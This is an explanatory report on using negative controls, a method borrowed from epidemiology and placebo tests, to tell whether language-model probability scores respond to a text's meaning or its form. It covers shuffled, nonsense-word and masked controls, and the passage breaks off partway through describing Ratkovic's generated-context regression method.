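# Generated text as a negative control for telling meaning from form in language model predictions

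## What is a negative control, and why would anyone use one on a language model?

A negative control is a comparison in which the effect under study cannot occur. If the comparison shows an effect anyway, something else must have produced it, and may also have produced the result the researcher cares about. Laboratory scientists routinely run negative controls, and epidemiologists took up the idea in earnest after 2010. Ratkovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference*, extended the idea to language models, the programs that underlie chatbots, to separate the properties of a text that the models' predictions depend on.

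A language model can estimate how probable a reply is, given the remark before it. If the probability is high, the model may have responded to what the remark says, or to its length, grammar or particular words. Researchers need a negative control because they can't tell which from the probability alone.

### How a language model scores a text

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To score a text that already exists, a researcher feeds it in and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact follows. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers usually add logarithms instead, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability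 Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, do:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". This sum is the text's score, or log-probability, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A score is never above zero, and more probable texts have scores closer to zero.

Whatever stands before a token is its context, so putting a remark in front of a reply changes the reply's score. (Ratkovic uses "context" more narrowly, for a passage that a model writes around a text and in which that text might plausibly appear. Such a passage is a generated context.)

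In an invented example, one speaker says, "The last train has gone," and another replies, "Call a taxi." Each word of the reply counts as one token, and the full stop is ignored. Without the remark, a model might give the three words probabilities of 0.002, 0.3 and 0.05, for a score of about −10.4 nats. After the remark, the probabilities might be 0.02, 0.4 and 0.25, for a score of about −6.2. The remark raises the score by 4.2 nats, making the reply about 67 times as probable.

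The score may have risen because of what the remark means, since people who have missed the last train need another way home. But "train" and "taxi" also appear together in all sorts of text, including text where nobody has missed a train. A short, conversational sentence also makes another one more likely, whatever the two are about. Each of these would raise the score, and we can't tell from the figure of 4.2 nats how much each contributed.

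Hu and colleagues give this mixing a formal shape. In their account a string's probability depends on two hidden things: the message m that somebody wanted to convey, and whether that person put it into words without a grammatical error, which they write as g (1 for yes, 0 for no). Adding up over all the possibilities gives

P(string) = Σ P(string | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m).

The last factor makes it hard to judge grammar from a score. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical, because people rarely mention anyone named Cordelia. A likely message can even outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

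A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on the choice among synonyms. Each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) therefore also tries measures that adjust for the number of tokens. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability. In the invented example, "Call a cab" takes probability away from "Call a taxi", although both give the same advice.

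The usual way around these problems is to compare scores instead of interpreting each one alone. Linguists use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in as little as possible, so that length, vocabulary and message roughly cancel out. In tests by Hu and colleagues, models gave the grammatical member of a pair the higher score about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by score alone, none of five scoring formulas did better than 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is not very large, but it remains even with the formulas that correct for length or word frequency. A negative control also relies on comparison, but it answers a different question.

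### Form, meaning and the words in between

In this report, form means word order, grammar, length and layout, and meaning is what the text says. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who called the two sides of a linguistic sign the signifier and the signified. The paper tests models on pairs of sentences that vary one side at a time. For example, "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter" differ in form, while "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks" have the same grammar but differ in meaning, since only a helmet can absorb shocks.

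The helmet pair also shows where the distinction between form and meaning becomes unclear. Replacing "helmet" with "cap" changes what the sentence says, but it also brings in a word that has a different frequency and tends to appear near different words. A model could prefer the helmet sentence because it has some grasp of helmets, or because "helmet" and "shocks" often appear near each other. Whether these are really two explanations is disputed. Vocabulary therefore belongs partly to form and partly to meaning. Using a synonym doesn't solve the problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, sentences with different words always convey at least slightly different messages.

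In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model where Paris is located, and it correctly answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech (adverb, verb, name, verb). The researchers suggest that the model may rely too heavily on syntax. That may be right, but the nonsense question also keeps the word "Paris", and "France" is a good guess after "Paris" in almost any sentence, so this one example doesn't show whether grammar or vocabulary produced the answer. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and semantics are hard to separate completely, and they narrow "syntax" to patterns of parts of speech to make the problem manageable.

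### The laboratory idea, carried over to text

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen brought negative controls from the laboratory into their field in 2010. They described how experimenters leave out an essential ingredient, inactivate the active one, or look for an effect that the supposed mechanism makes impossible. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit the three with making the term popular among epidemiologists, and trace the reasoning back to Austin Bradford Hill's criterion that a real cause should have specific effects.

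Epidemiologists study how an exposure, such as a vaccine, affects an outcome, such as hospital admission. They use two kinds of negative control. A negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome, and a negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect. Both must also share the sources of bias in the original comparison, which can be hard to ensure. For example, an influenza vaccine cannot prevent broken bones, so broken bones can serve as a negative control outcome. If vaccinated people break fewer bones, they were probably sturdier or more careful to begin with, and the same difference may make the vaccine look more effective against influenza than it is.

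All three laboratory practices have a counterpart in text.

One kind of negative control leaves out an ingredient, as when a biologist runs an assay without the reagent that is supposed to produce the signal. The simplest equivalent for a language model is to delete the remark before scoring the reply. A masked control instead replaces every token of the remark with a placeholder, which removes the words but keeps the length. If "Call a taxi" scores as well after the placeholders as after the remark, the news about the train did not help the model predict the reply.

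**Inactivating the active ingredient.** The experimenter keeps the preparation whole but disables one component, as when a chemist heats an enzyme until it stops working. The nonsense-word control is meant to disable meaning. "The dask plin has vorbed" keeps the grammatical frame of "The last train has gone" but replaces its content words with invented ones. The shuffled control, "gone the has train last", keeps every word but disables word order. The right control depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling can help test whether the model responds to the sentence's structure, but not whether it responds to the word "train", which is still present. A chemist can check separately that the enzyme is inactive, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a shuffled sentence has lost its meaning for a model.

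*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) used a negative control to test a small model trained only on French. Putting a block of French–English vocabulary before English test questions appeared to raise the model's results by 5 to 9 percentage points on three tasks, suggesting that it was using the translations. The researchers then repeated the test with the wording of the answer template held constant and added a comparison with a block of unrelated vocabulary. Compared with no block, the relevant vocabulary raised results by 2.33 points and the unrelated vocabulary by 2.60. Part of the original effect had come from a change in the template, and the rest did not depend on what the vocabulary said. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses the same kind of control throughout its study of whether small code-writing models use information about their own errors. It pairs each condition with a placebo that has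 the same structure but none of the content relevant to the task.

**Looking for an impossible effect.** *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the internal components of jealousy in language models. It includes factors that should matter, such as another person's superiority, and one that should not, the day of the week. A weekday effect would suggest that the method was picking up statistical artifacts. For the train example, a researcher could score an unrelated sentence such as "Copper conducts electricity" after the remark. If its score also rose by about 4 nats, the rise for "Call a taxi" would seem to come from having any English sentence before it. Ratkovic's masked, shuffled and nonsense-word controls belong with the first two practices because they all alter the earlier text rather than substitute a different outcome.

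### Hidden causes in a corpus, bundled features in an experiment

Two different problems can make the meaning of one text appear to influence another, and negative controls serve a different purpose in each.

Confounding can arise in a corpus, a collection of texts that people have already written. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied conversations on a crisis counseling service. Suppose that clients feel better after talking to counselors who use positive language. The language may have helped, or congenial clients, who would have been easier to satisfy anyway, may have drawn positive remarks out of their counselors. In the second case, the client's disposition influences both what the counselor says and how the conversation ends. A common cause like this is a confounder, and if nobody has recorded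 it, it is an unmeasured confounder. Topic and speaker are the obvious candidates in any dialogue. For example, two people stranded on a train platform will talk about trains and taxis whether or not either remark prompts the other.

In an experiment on a model, the researcher chooses the input, so no outside factor confounds that choice. But nobody can change one feature of a text and leave all the others alone. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe language as "highly aliased", meaning that its features correlate with one another. Assigning texts to readers at random removes outside confounding, but a text with factual errors may also be inflammatory, and readers react to the whole text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes this as a design limitation, since researchers can usually randomize whole texts but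 want to know the effects of features inside them.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed. They could not distinguish the difference between the two rates from chance, so the 14.9% alone could be mistaken for gender bias. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, because it changes words, syntax and token statistics along with the attribute the researcher meant to change.

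Some researchers also call this second problem confounding. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) uses the word for cases in which changing one variable in a prompt shifts others that the prompt leaves unstated. This usage blurs a difference that matters for negative controls. A hidden common cause acts on both texts from outside, whereas bundled features are inside the text that the researcher changed, and their effects on the model are real.

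The word "control" therefore means something different in each setting. In a corpus, a negative control is a check for hidden shared causes. An analyst of the counseling data might check whether a counselor's positive language "predicts" the mood of the client's opening message, which the client wrote before the counselor had typed anything. The true effect is zero, so any association points to a shared cause. In an experiment on a model, the control is more like a placebo, and the analyst has no reason to expect zero. Suppose that "gone the has train last" raises the score of "Call a taxi" by 3 nats, compared with 4.2 for the intact remark. The 3 nats are an effect of the words themselves, which the shuffling kept, and not of a hidden cause. The remaining 1.2 nats come from whatever the shuffling changed, possibly including the oddity of a scrambled sentence.

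Experiments can also be confounded. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) imagines a study that randomly assigns people to a rude chatbot. A therapist coaxes the chatbot back to civility, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange gets worse. The researcher randomized the chatbot's instructions, but by the second or third message the effect of rudeness is confounded, because the rudeness each person meets depends on that person's character, which may also shape the attitudes the study measures.

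In Ratkovic's application to dialogue, people produced the remarks and replies, so a shared topic or the speakers' familiarity with each other may link them. But a model supplies the scores, and the researcher can edit what it reads. If a shuffled remark still predicts the reply across many pairs, the words it still contains may have affected the model's prediction, or the two speakers may have been discussing the same thing.

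## What must be true for a negative control to be informative?

Epidemiologists have worked out the conditions under which they can attribute an association in a negative control to a hidden common cause. Economists and political scientists have separately arrived at much the same conditions. A shuffled remark, or any other altered text, must also meet these conditions to serve as a negative control.

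### The vaccine that seemed to prevent injuries

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over during an eight-year period and compared those vaccinated against influenza with those who were not. Vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people during the influenza season and 0.39 times the risk before it. For pneumonia hospitalization, the ratios were 0.72 before the season, 0.82 during it and 0.95 afterward. The apparent benefit was therefore greater before the season, when there was little influenza to protect against, than during it. The researchers concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in the medical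 records moved the estimates even further from 1.

Injuries provide another negative control outcome. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, cite a risk ratio of 0.82 for influenza hospitalization (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92) and 0.83 for hospitalization after injury (0.75 to 0.91). They report the 0.82 for the period after the influenza season, so it is a different estimate from the in-season 0.82 for pneumonia. The vaccine can't have caused the 17% reduction in hospitalization after injury, which probably came from a hidden difference between the groups, perhaps in how well people looked after their health.

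We could conclude that the two ratios cancel, and so that the vaccine does nothing, only if the hidden difference lowered the risks of influenza and injury by the same proportion. We can't establish this from the injury figure.

### The assumptions in symbols and in words

Shi and colleagues call the exposure (vaccination) A and the outcome (influenza hospitalization) Y. X stands for recorded characteristics such as age, and U for the unmeasured confounder, the habit of looking after one's health. The negative control outcome, W, is injury. For the negative control exposure, Z, they suggest a record of annual wellness visits, which reflect the same habit but are unlikely to cause influenza hospitalization.

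Y(a) is the outcome that a person would have at exposure level a, whatever their actual exposure, and it equals the observed Y when A = a. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". Most observational studies assume that X contains every common cause of exposure and outcome. Negative control methods replace this with a weaker assumption, latent ignorability:

A ⊥ Y(a) | U, X

Among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same health habits (U), the vaccinated and the unvaccinated would have fared the same under the same treatment. Adjusting for U along with the recorded characteristics would therefore remove the confounding, if someone could measure U.

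The exclusion restrictions are the "negative" part of a negative control:

W(a, z) = W and Y(a, z) = Y(a)

Here (a, z) means setting the exposure to a and the control exposure to z. Neither vaccination nor wellness visits change a person's injuries, and wellness visits don't change influenza hospitalization once vaccination is fixed. Two independence conditions go with these restrictions: W ⊥ A | U, X and Z ⊥ (Y(a), W) | U, X. They rule out any further hidden cause linking the controls to the other variables.

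An exclusion restriction can fail indirectly. If influenza leaves an elderly person weak enough to fall, the vaccine prevents some injuries by preventing influenza. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. Studies of air pollution had used hospital admissions for non-respiratory illness as a negative control outcome, but pollution raised those admissions too, because a surge of respiratory patients congested the hospitals.

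Comparability requires that both controls depend on the hidden cause:

not (W ⊥ U | X) and not (Z ⊥ U | A, X)

The hidden cause that biases the original comparison must also affect the negative control. A variable unrelated to everything would satisfy the exclusion restrictions but detect nothing. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives an example that meets both requirements. Suppose a researcher suspects that fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause seizures. Doctors prescribe macrolides, another class of antibiotics, for the same respiratory infections, and macrolides don't raise the risk of seizures. If patients on macrolides also have more seizures, the infections are a likely explanation.

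These assumptions are enough to detect a bias. To remove one without assuming a particular statistical model, Shi and colleagues add two more. Positivity means that every combination of exposure and control exposure occurs at every level of X:

0 < P(A = a, Z = z | X) < 1

If everyone who attended wellness visits also got vaccinated, there would be no vaccine-free visitors to compare with the rest. Completeness is more abstract. For any function g (with finite variance),

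if E[g(W) | Z = z, A = a, X] = 0 for almost all z and a, then g(W) = 0,

where E means the average. If some aspect of W averaged zero at every value of Z, then Z would provide no information about that aspect, or about whatever part of U lay behind it. Completeness rules this out. When U has only two values, it is enough for Z and W to have at least two values each and for the average of W to change with Z.

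Shi and colleagues also recommend checking that the controls have enough statistical power to detect a bias that exists. If injuries were very rare, or only weakly related to health habits, even a large study could miss the confounding.

### From detecting a bias to removing it

A researcher can detect a bias by finding an association where no effect is possible. Removing the bias also requires knowing its size on the scale of the original outcome. That size can be calculated with a few lines of algebra if there is a negative control of each kind and the relationships are linear.

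Leave out the recorded characteristics for simplicity. Let b be the true effect of the exposure on the outcome, and let uY and uW be the effects of the confounder on the outcome and on the control outcome:

E[Y | A, U] = constant + b·A + uY·U

E[W | A, U] = constant + uW·U

A is absent from the equation for W because of the exclusion restriction. The confounder is associated with both exposures:

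E[U | A, Z] = constant + cA·A + cZ·Z

Nobody can observe U, but substituting this expression for it leaves only observable variables:

E[Y | A, Z] = constant + (b + uY·cA)·A + uY·cZ·Z

E[W | A, Z] = constant + uW·cA·A + uW·cZ·Z

Ordinary regression can estimate all four coefficients. Call the coefficient of A in the model for Y dAY, and name the others in the same way. The coefficient dAY mixes the true effect with a bias of uY·cA. The coefficient dAW is pure bias, but on the scale of W. Dividing dZY by dZW cancels cZ and leaves uY/uW, which converts the bias from the scale of W to the scale of Y. The result is

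effect = dAY − dAW × dZY / dZW

In an invented example, each unit of the exposure lowers the outcome by 2. Each unit of the confounder raises the outcome by 3 and the control outcome by 1.5. The confounder is 0.8 higher for each unit of the exposure and 0.5 higher for each unit of the control exposure.

| Coefficient | How it arises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| dAY | −2 + 3 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| dAW | 1.5 × 0.8 | 1.2 |
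| dZY | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| dZW | 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |

A researcher who ignored the confounder would report that the exposure raises the outcome by 0.4, when it actually lowers it by 2. The formula gives the true effect, 0.4 − 1.2 × 1.5 / 0.75 = 0.4 − 2.4 = −2.

Suppose the control exposure has a small direct effect of 0.3 on the outcome, which violates the exclusion restriction. Then dZY becomes 1.8, and the formula gives 0.4 − 1.2 × 1.8 / 0.75 = −2.48. This estimate is still much closer to the true effect than 0.4, but there would be no way to detect the error from the data.

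The error from a direct effect depends on how closely the control exposure tracks the confounder. If cZ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, dZW would fall to 0.15. Without a direct effect, dZY would be 0.3 and the formula would still give −2. With the same direct effect of 0.3, dZY would be 0.6 and the estimate would be −4.4, which is as far from the true value of −2 as the uncorrected 0.4 is. An even weaker control would do worse than no correction. The formula fails when dZW is 0, because either there is no confounding to remove or the controls don't track it.

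A second hidden cause can also make the formula give the wrong answer. Suppose it adds 1 to dAY and 0.1 to dAW but has no association with the control exposure once the original exposure is fixed. The formula then gives 1.4 − 1.3 × 2 = −1.2 instead of −2, because it applies a conversion rate of 2 to the bias from both causes, and that rate is right only for the first.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2022), in *Negative controls*, tested a more general version of the two-control method on numerical examples with yes-or-no variables and found similar problems. They broke one assumption at a time by letting the exposure affect the control outcome, letting the control exposure affect the outcome, or giving the confounder more categories than the controls could represent. In some settings, the corrected estimate was considerably more biased than a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed people.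 They suggest that researchers sometimes settle for weaker assumptions that give only a range for the effect.

With a single control, the researcher has to assume the conversion rate. If the confounder affects Y and W equally, the bias is dAW. When W is the same outcome measured before the exposure, subtracting dAW is the difference-in-differences method. In the invented example, subtracting dAW gives 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which is wrong because the confounder affects Y twice as strongly as W. With only the control exposure, the researcher could assume that the confounder is equally associated with A and Z, then subtract dZY, which gives −1.1.

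A single negative control outcome can't guarantee that even the sign of an estimated effect is right. In *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) describe a linear model with a normally distributed confounder in which two different sets of parameters produce the same data on exposure, outcome and control outcome. Even knowing the confounder's distribution does not determine the sign of the effect. They therefore use a control exposure to find the confounding bridge, a function of the control outcome W that the confounder affects in the same way as it affects the outcome Y. In the linear case, this function is a straight line with slope uY/uW, the ratio of the confounder's effect on Y to its effect on W. When they applied the method to fine-particle air pollution, an apparently significant short-term effect on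 mortality shrank toward zero.

Subtracting a shuffled text's score from the original's is a one-control correction of this kind. It assumes that word choice, length and everything else the two versions share contribute equally to both scores.

### Altered outcomes, treatments and populations

Political scientists call these checks placebo tests. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, collected 110 of them from four journals and sorted them by whether the researcher had altered the outcome, the treatment (the exposure) or the population. They write any estimate as the sum of the true effect, bias and sampling error. In the placebo analysis, the true effect should be zero, and the bias should be zero if and only if the original analysis is unbiased. The two biases need not be equal, so testing for bias requires weaker assumptions than correcting for it.

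One study in their collection uses all three alterations. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared Ukrainian precincts with better and worse reception of Russian television news to test whether the news won votes for pro-Russian parties in 2014. But reception might have been better in places that already favored Russia.

- For an altered outcome, they used characteristics such as the share of Russian speakers in each precinct. These measurements predate the broadcasts, so the news can't have affected them.
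- For an altered treatment, they used reception of Russian sports channels, and found no greater support for pro-Russian parties where it was better. Eggers and colleagues note that sports have influenced politics elsewhere, so the exclusion restriction needs a defense.
- The altered population consisted of Ukrainians with satellite television, who didn't depend on the terrestrial signal. Here too signal quality was unrelated to support for Russia. But satellite owners may be richer and more mobile, so different confounders may affect them.

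In these terms, Ratkovic's controls alter the treatment, while scoring an unrelated sentence after the remark would alter the outcome. A control that alters the population is harder to find, but pairs of people who wrote about the same event without reading each other's messages might work, because they share a topic and neither could have influenced the other.

When a negative control uses an altered treatment, Eggers and colleagues recommend holding the original treatment constant in the regression. News reception and sports reception may be correlated for reasons that don't bias the study, such as flat terrain. If the news changes votes, sports reception will then correlate with votes too, even in an unconfounded study. This problem is likely to be much worse for text, because a shuffled remark contains exactly the same words as the original.

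Some placebo tests check for faulty standard errors instead of bias. Achen and Bartels argued that shark attacks off New Jersey reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in beach counties in 1916, with a p-value of 0.01. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis in 593 combinations of state and election year without a shark attack. They found a "significant" effect in 27% of them, where chance alone should have produced 5%. In 32%, the estimate was larger than the original. The original calculation had treated counties as independent, but neighboring counties tend to shift politically in the same direction. Replies from the same conversation are unlikely to be independent either.

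### Falsification tests for instruments

Economists often address confounding with an instrument, a variable that shifts the exposure, affects the outcome only through the exposure, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. For example, some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others, which changes who takes it for reasons that may be unrelated to the patient's health.

Shi and colleagues point out that a valid instrument also qualifies as a negative control exposure, even though it is independent of the hidden confounder, because comparability only has to hold once the exposure is fixed. For example, the instrument might be a doctor's preference for prescribing a drug. Among patients who took the drug, those with reluctant doctors probably had some other reason to take it, such as being sicker. Within that group, the doctor's preference therefore gives information about the confounder.

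Conversely, Danieli and colleagues ask how to use negative controls to detect an invalid instrument. They surveyed highly cited articles in leading economics journals and found that 51% of those using instruments included a falsification test. Most checked that the instrument was unrelated to a control outcome, such as an earlier value of the outcome. Others tested a control instrument, which resembles the original instrument but can't affect the exposure.

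Nunn and Qian, for example, studied whether US food aid prolongs or provokes conflict in the countries that receive it. They used American wheat production as an instrument for aid. Weather affects the wheat harvest, so the instrument would be invalid if the same weather also influenced conflict abroad. Oranges depend on similar weather, but the US doesn't send them as food aid, so orange production can serve as a control instrument.

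The test works only if the researcher holds wheat production constant. Good weather raises both wheat and orange harvests, so oranges will otherwise correlate with conflict through wheat and food aid, even when the instrument is valid. Only 24% of the papers with a control instrument took this step. When Danieli and colleagues reran the food aid test both ways, the alternative crops appeared related to conflict when wheat was omitted but not when it was included.

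A test can also raise a false alarm because the regression has the wrong shape. If a valid instrument has a curved effect on the outcome and the researcher fits a straight line, a control instrument may pick up the curvature the line misses. Danieli and colleagues show that this can happen even when the instrument is randomly assigned, and they recommend more flexible models when there is enough data. This matters for text because there is no reason to expect a model's score to change linearly with the length or frequency of the preceding words.

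Using several controls can reveal problems that one misses. In studies of Chinese imports and of school lotteries, a single control outcome showed nothing wrong, but tests with several rejected both designs. Danieli and colleagues traced the rejection in the school study to the way the instrument combined lottery results with the quality of each pupil's neighborhood school. Using the lottery results alone solved the problem. The new estimates were noisier but gave no grounds to reject the study's main conclusions.

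### How to read a null or non-null result

A placebo test "fails" if it finds an association and "passes" if it doesn't. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what either result implies. Let p0 be the probability of failure when the original design is sound, and p1 the probability when it has the suspected flaw. After x failures in n independent tests,

odds that the design is sound = prior odds × [p0^x (1 − p0)^(n − x)] / [p1^x (1 − p1)^(n − x)]

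The test is informative only if p1 is greater than p0. Suppose p0 is 0.05 and p1 is 0.8. A failure then divides the odds by 16, and a pass multiplies them by 4.75. But if the test is weak, with a p1 of only 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

A broken exclusion restriction also ruins the test, by raising p0, the probability that a sound design fails it. If a sound design would fail 70% of the time because the control has an effect of its own, a failure barely changes the odds that the design is flawed. Large samples make this worse because they make even a trivial direct effect detectable. Someone who scores hundreds of thousands of texts will almost certainly find some association between shuffled remarks and the replies, whatever the reason.

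Researchers often read too much into a null result. The Finnish vaccine study *Spotlight influenza* (2021) used off-season hospitalization for respiratory infection as its negative control outcome. It treated residual confounding as unlikely if the 95% confidence interval of the adjusted hazard ratio included 1. But an interval can include 1 because it is wide. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that two opposing biases may cancel in the control, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the original comparison. Researchers also usually hope for a null result when they test their own designs. Eggers and colleagues recommend registering the tests in advance so that nobody can choose among them afterward.

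A non-null result shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that confounding is the cause. Measurement error, missing data, the selection of participants, or an effect that the researcher wrongly ruled out can also produce an association in the control. Even if there is confounding, it may be too small to matter for the original estimate.

An imperfect control can still be useful if its result is null. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work on control exposures that violate the exclusion restriction but share the confounder. If such a control has no association with the outcome once the exposure is fixed, there is probably neither a direct effect nor confounding, unless the two cancel. By the same reasoning, it would be reassuring if a shuffled text added nothing to the prediction, even if some of its meaning had survived, but the result would be ambiguous if the text did add something.

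### Why the data can't choose the control

Shi and colleagues stress that no test can establish the exclusion restrictions without further assumptions. Researchers have to argue for them from knowledge of the subject. The most convincing arguments rely on time or distance. Tomorrow's air pollution can't have caused today's asthma attacks, and pollution in a distant city shouldn't have either. Studies of sigmoidoscopy, which screens only the lower part of the colon, have used deaths from tumors higher up as a negative control outcome.

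Even timing can be disputed, as the systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (2015) describes for influenza vaccines. Hak and colleagues suggested that influenza might circulate shortly before and after the official season and raise mortality for months after an illness. The vaccine could then have a real effect in the "off-season", and the negative control would not be valid. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that frail patients often get vaccinated, which doesn't fit the idea that unvaccinated frail people explain the off-season results. Wong and colleagues then analyzed the same data with an instrumental variable, and the off-season effect disappeared. That favors the bias explanation, but interpreting the original numbers required knowledge of the virus, the patients and the vaccination program.

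For text, the relevant subject knowledge is what a language model can recover from scrambled, invented or missing words. Researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can run experiments on the model itself.

Applied to a negative control made of text, the requirements are:

- **A named source of bias.** The researcher specifies the shared topic, vocabulary, length or other feature that might explain the original result.
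- **Exclusion.** The altered text lacks the property under study. A control for meaning must not convey that meaning to the model.
- **Comparability.** The altered text keeps the suspected source of bias, and the model responds to it. For subtraction to work, the response must also be equally strong in both versions.
- **Conditioning.** The analysis holds the original text constant when it tests whether the altered one predicts the outcome.
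- **Separate variation.** The original and the control vary independently enough for a regression to tell them apart.
- **Breadth.** The controls cover all the important hidden causes, not just one.
- **A suitable model.** Curved relationships don't appear as effects of the control, and the standard errors allow for related texts.
- **Power.** The test would probably detect a bias large enough to change the conclusion.

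## How does the method with generated contexts work, and what did it find?

Social scientists usually test whether one thing predicts another by running a regression and reporting a coefficient with a standard error. This is hard with text, and hardest when the predictor and the outcome are both texts, such as a remark and its reply. Ratkovic designed a method that makes ordinary regression possible in this case, and it includes the shuffled, nonsense-word and masked controls.

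### The case for regressing text on text

Researchers usually turn text into numbers before they analyze it. They count words, estimate how much of a text concerns each topic, or compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Schwitter and Bach illustrate how sociologists can learn an unobserved treatment or outcome from text. But word counts ignore word order, and analysts tend to treat embeddings as exact measurements. Most methods also allow text on only one side of a regression. To Ratkovic's knowledge, nobody had regressed text on text with valid standard errors.

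A language model already provides the probability of one text given another, which such a regression needs. It can score any reply, however unusual, without the researcher first reducing the reply to a topic or a sentiment. If the controls work as Ratkovic intends, one regression can also divide the model's prediction among meaning, grammar and vocabulary, with a standard error for each. Someone studying parliament could test whether ministers' answers depend on the meaning of members' questions or only on how members phrase them. Human coders would struggle to judge meaning and phrasing separately.

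Ratkovic uses generated contexts to estimate uncertainty, which fixed embeddings don't provide. Statisticians often use data augmentation to handle a missing value, simulating it many times to see how much the result varies. Ratkovic's method, context augmentation, treats the passage around a text as the missing value. It also draws on the linguist Zellig Harris's argument that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

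A simpler use of generated contexts is the two-sample test, which needs no shuffled or nonsense text. For each text in two groups, the model writes contexts with a gap in the middle, and the researcher checks whether texts fit the gaps better in their own group's contexts than in the other group's. Half of the texts supply the contexts and the other half fill the gaps, so no text is tested in a context that the model wrote from it. The halves then swap roles, and the procedure runs on 25 random splits. When Ratkovic randomly divided synthetic texts from a single category, such as animals or cities, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be when there is no difference. He then reanalyzed 1,034 answers from an experiment in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. Participants had read about a man, with or without a criminal record, who entered the United States illegally,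 and explained whether he should go to jail. The test statistic was 858.49 on 1 degree of freedom, compared with 18.62 on 10 for a topic model. A run with five contexts per answer took almost 34 hours on one graphics processor, but even one context for every ten answers gave a t-statistic of 14.1. The prompts for the contexts included the description that each participant had read, which probably made the test more powerful. This shouldn't create a false difference, because if both groups had written the same kinds of answers, one group's answers would fit any set of contexts as well as the other's.

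The announcement for Ratkovic's February 2026 talk in Munich still cited the June 2025 text. The University of Mannheim's *Talk at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich* adds "Concordance" to the title but repeats the abstract, and the university's *Current projects* page lists an August 2026 keynote under the original title.

### From a remark to a row of data

The regression starts from pairs made up of a predictor text and an outcome text. Ratkovic used FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, both to write the contexts and to compute the scores. He chose it because it was the smallest model that wrote reasonable contexts, and because running a model locally makes the results easier to replicate and keeps the data private.

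The model first writes several contexts from the predictor text alone. In the toy study, Ratkovic asked it to imagine a paragraph containing the remark and to write a "detailed reflection that captures its essence". For a later study of conversations, the prompt also included a description of the puzzle the speakers were solving and a request for comments on their strategic reasoning and the influence of group consensus. The model chose each token at random from the 50 most probable (top-k sampling), in proportion to their probabilities (a temperature of 1.0), so each run could produce a different context.

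The next step is to build the three controls. For "The soundtrack was mesmerizing", Ratkovic gives these examples:

- **Shuffled control:** "was mesmerizing the soundtrack"
- **Nonsense-word control:** "The ziggflorp was blarptastic"
- **Masked control:** four placeholders in a row

A simple program can shuffle or mask a sentence, but the language model generates the nonsense-word control. The prompt contains worked examples of identifying a sentence's nouns, verbs and adjectives and replacing them with invented words, while keeping the articles and prepositions. Ratkovic raised the temperature to 1.2 for this step, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A token that was 10 times as probable as another becomes only about 6.8 times as probable.

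Ratkovic's introduction describes replacing each word with a random word of the same part of speech, but the later description and the prompt call for invented words, so it isn't entirely clear what this control should contain. Random real words might turn "The last train has gone" into "The green uncle has melted", which is strange but still means something.

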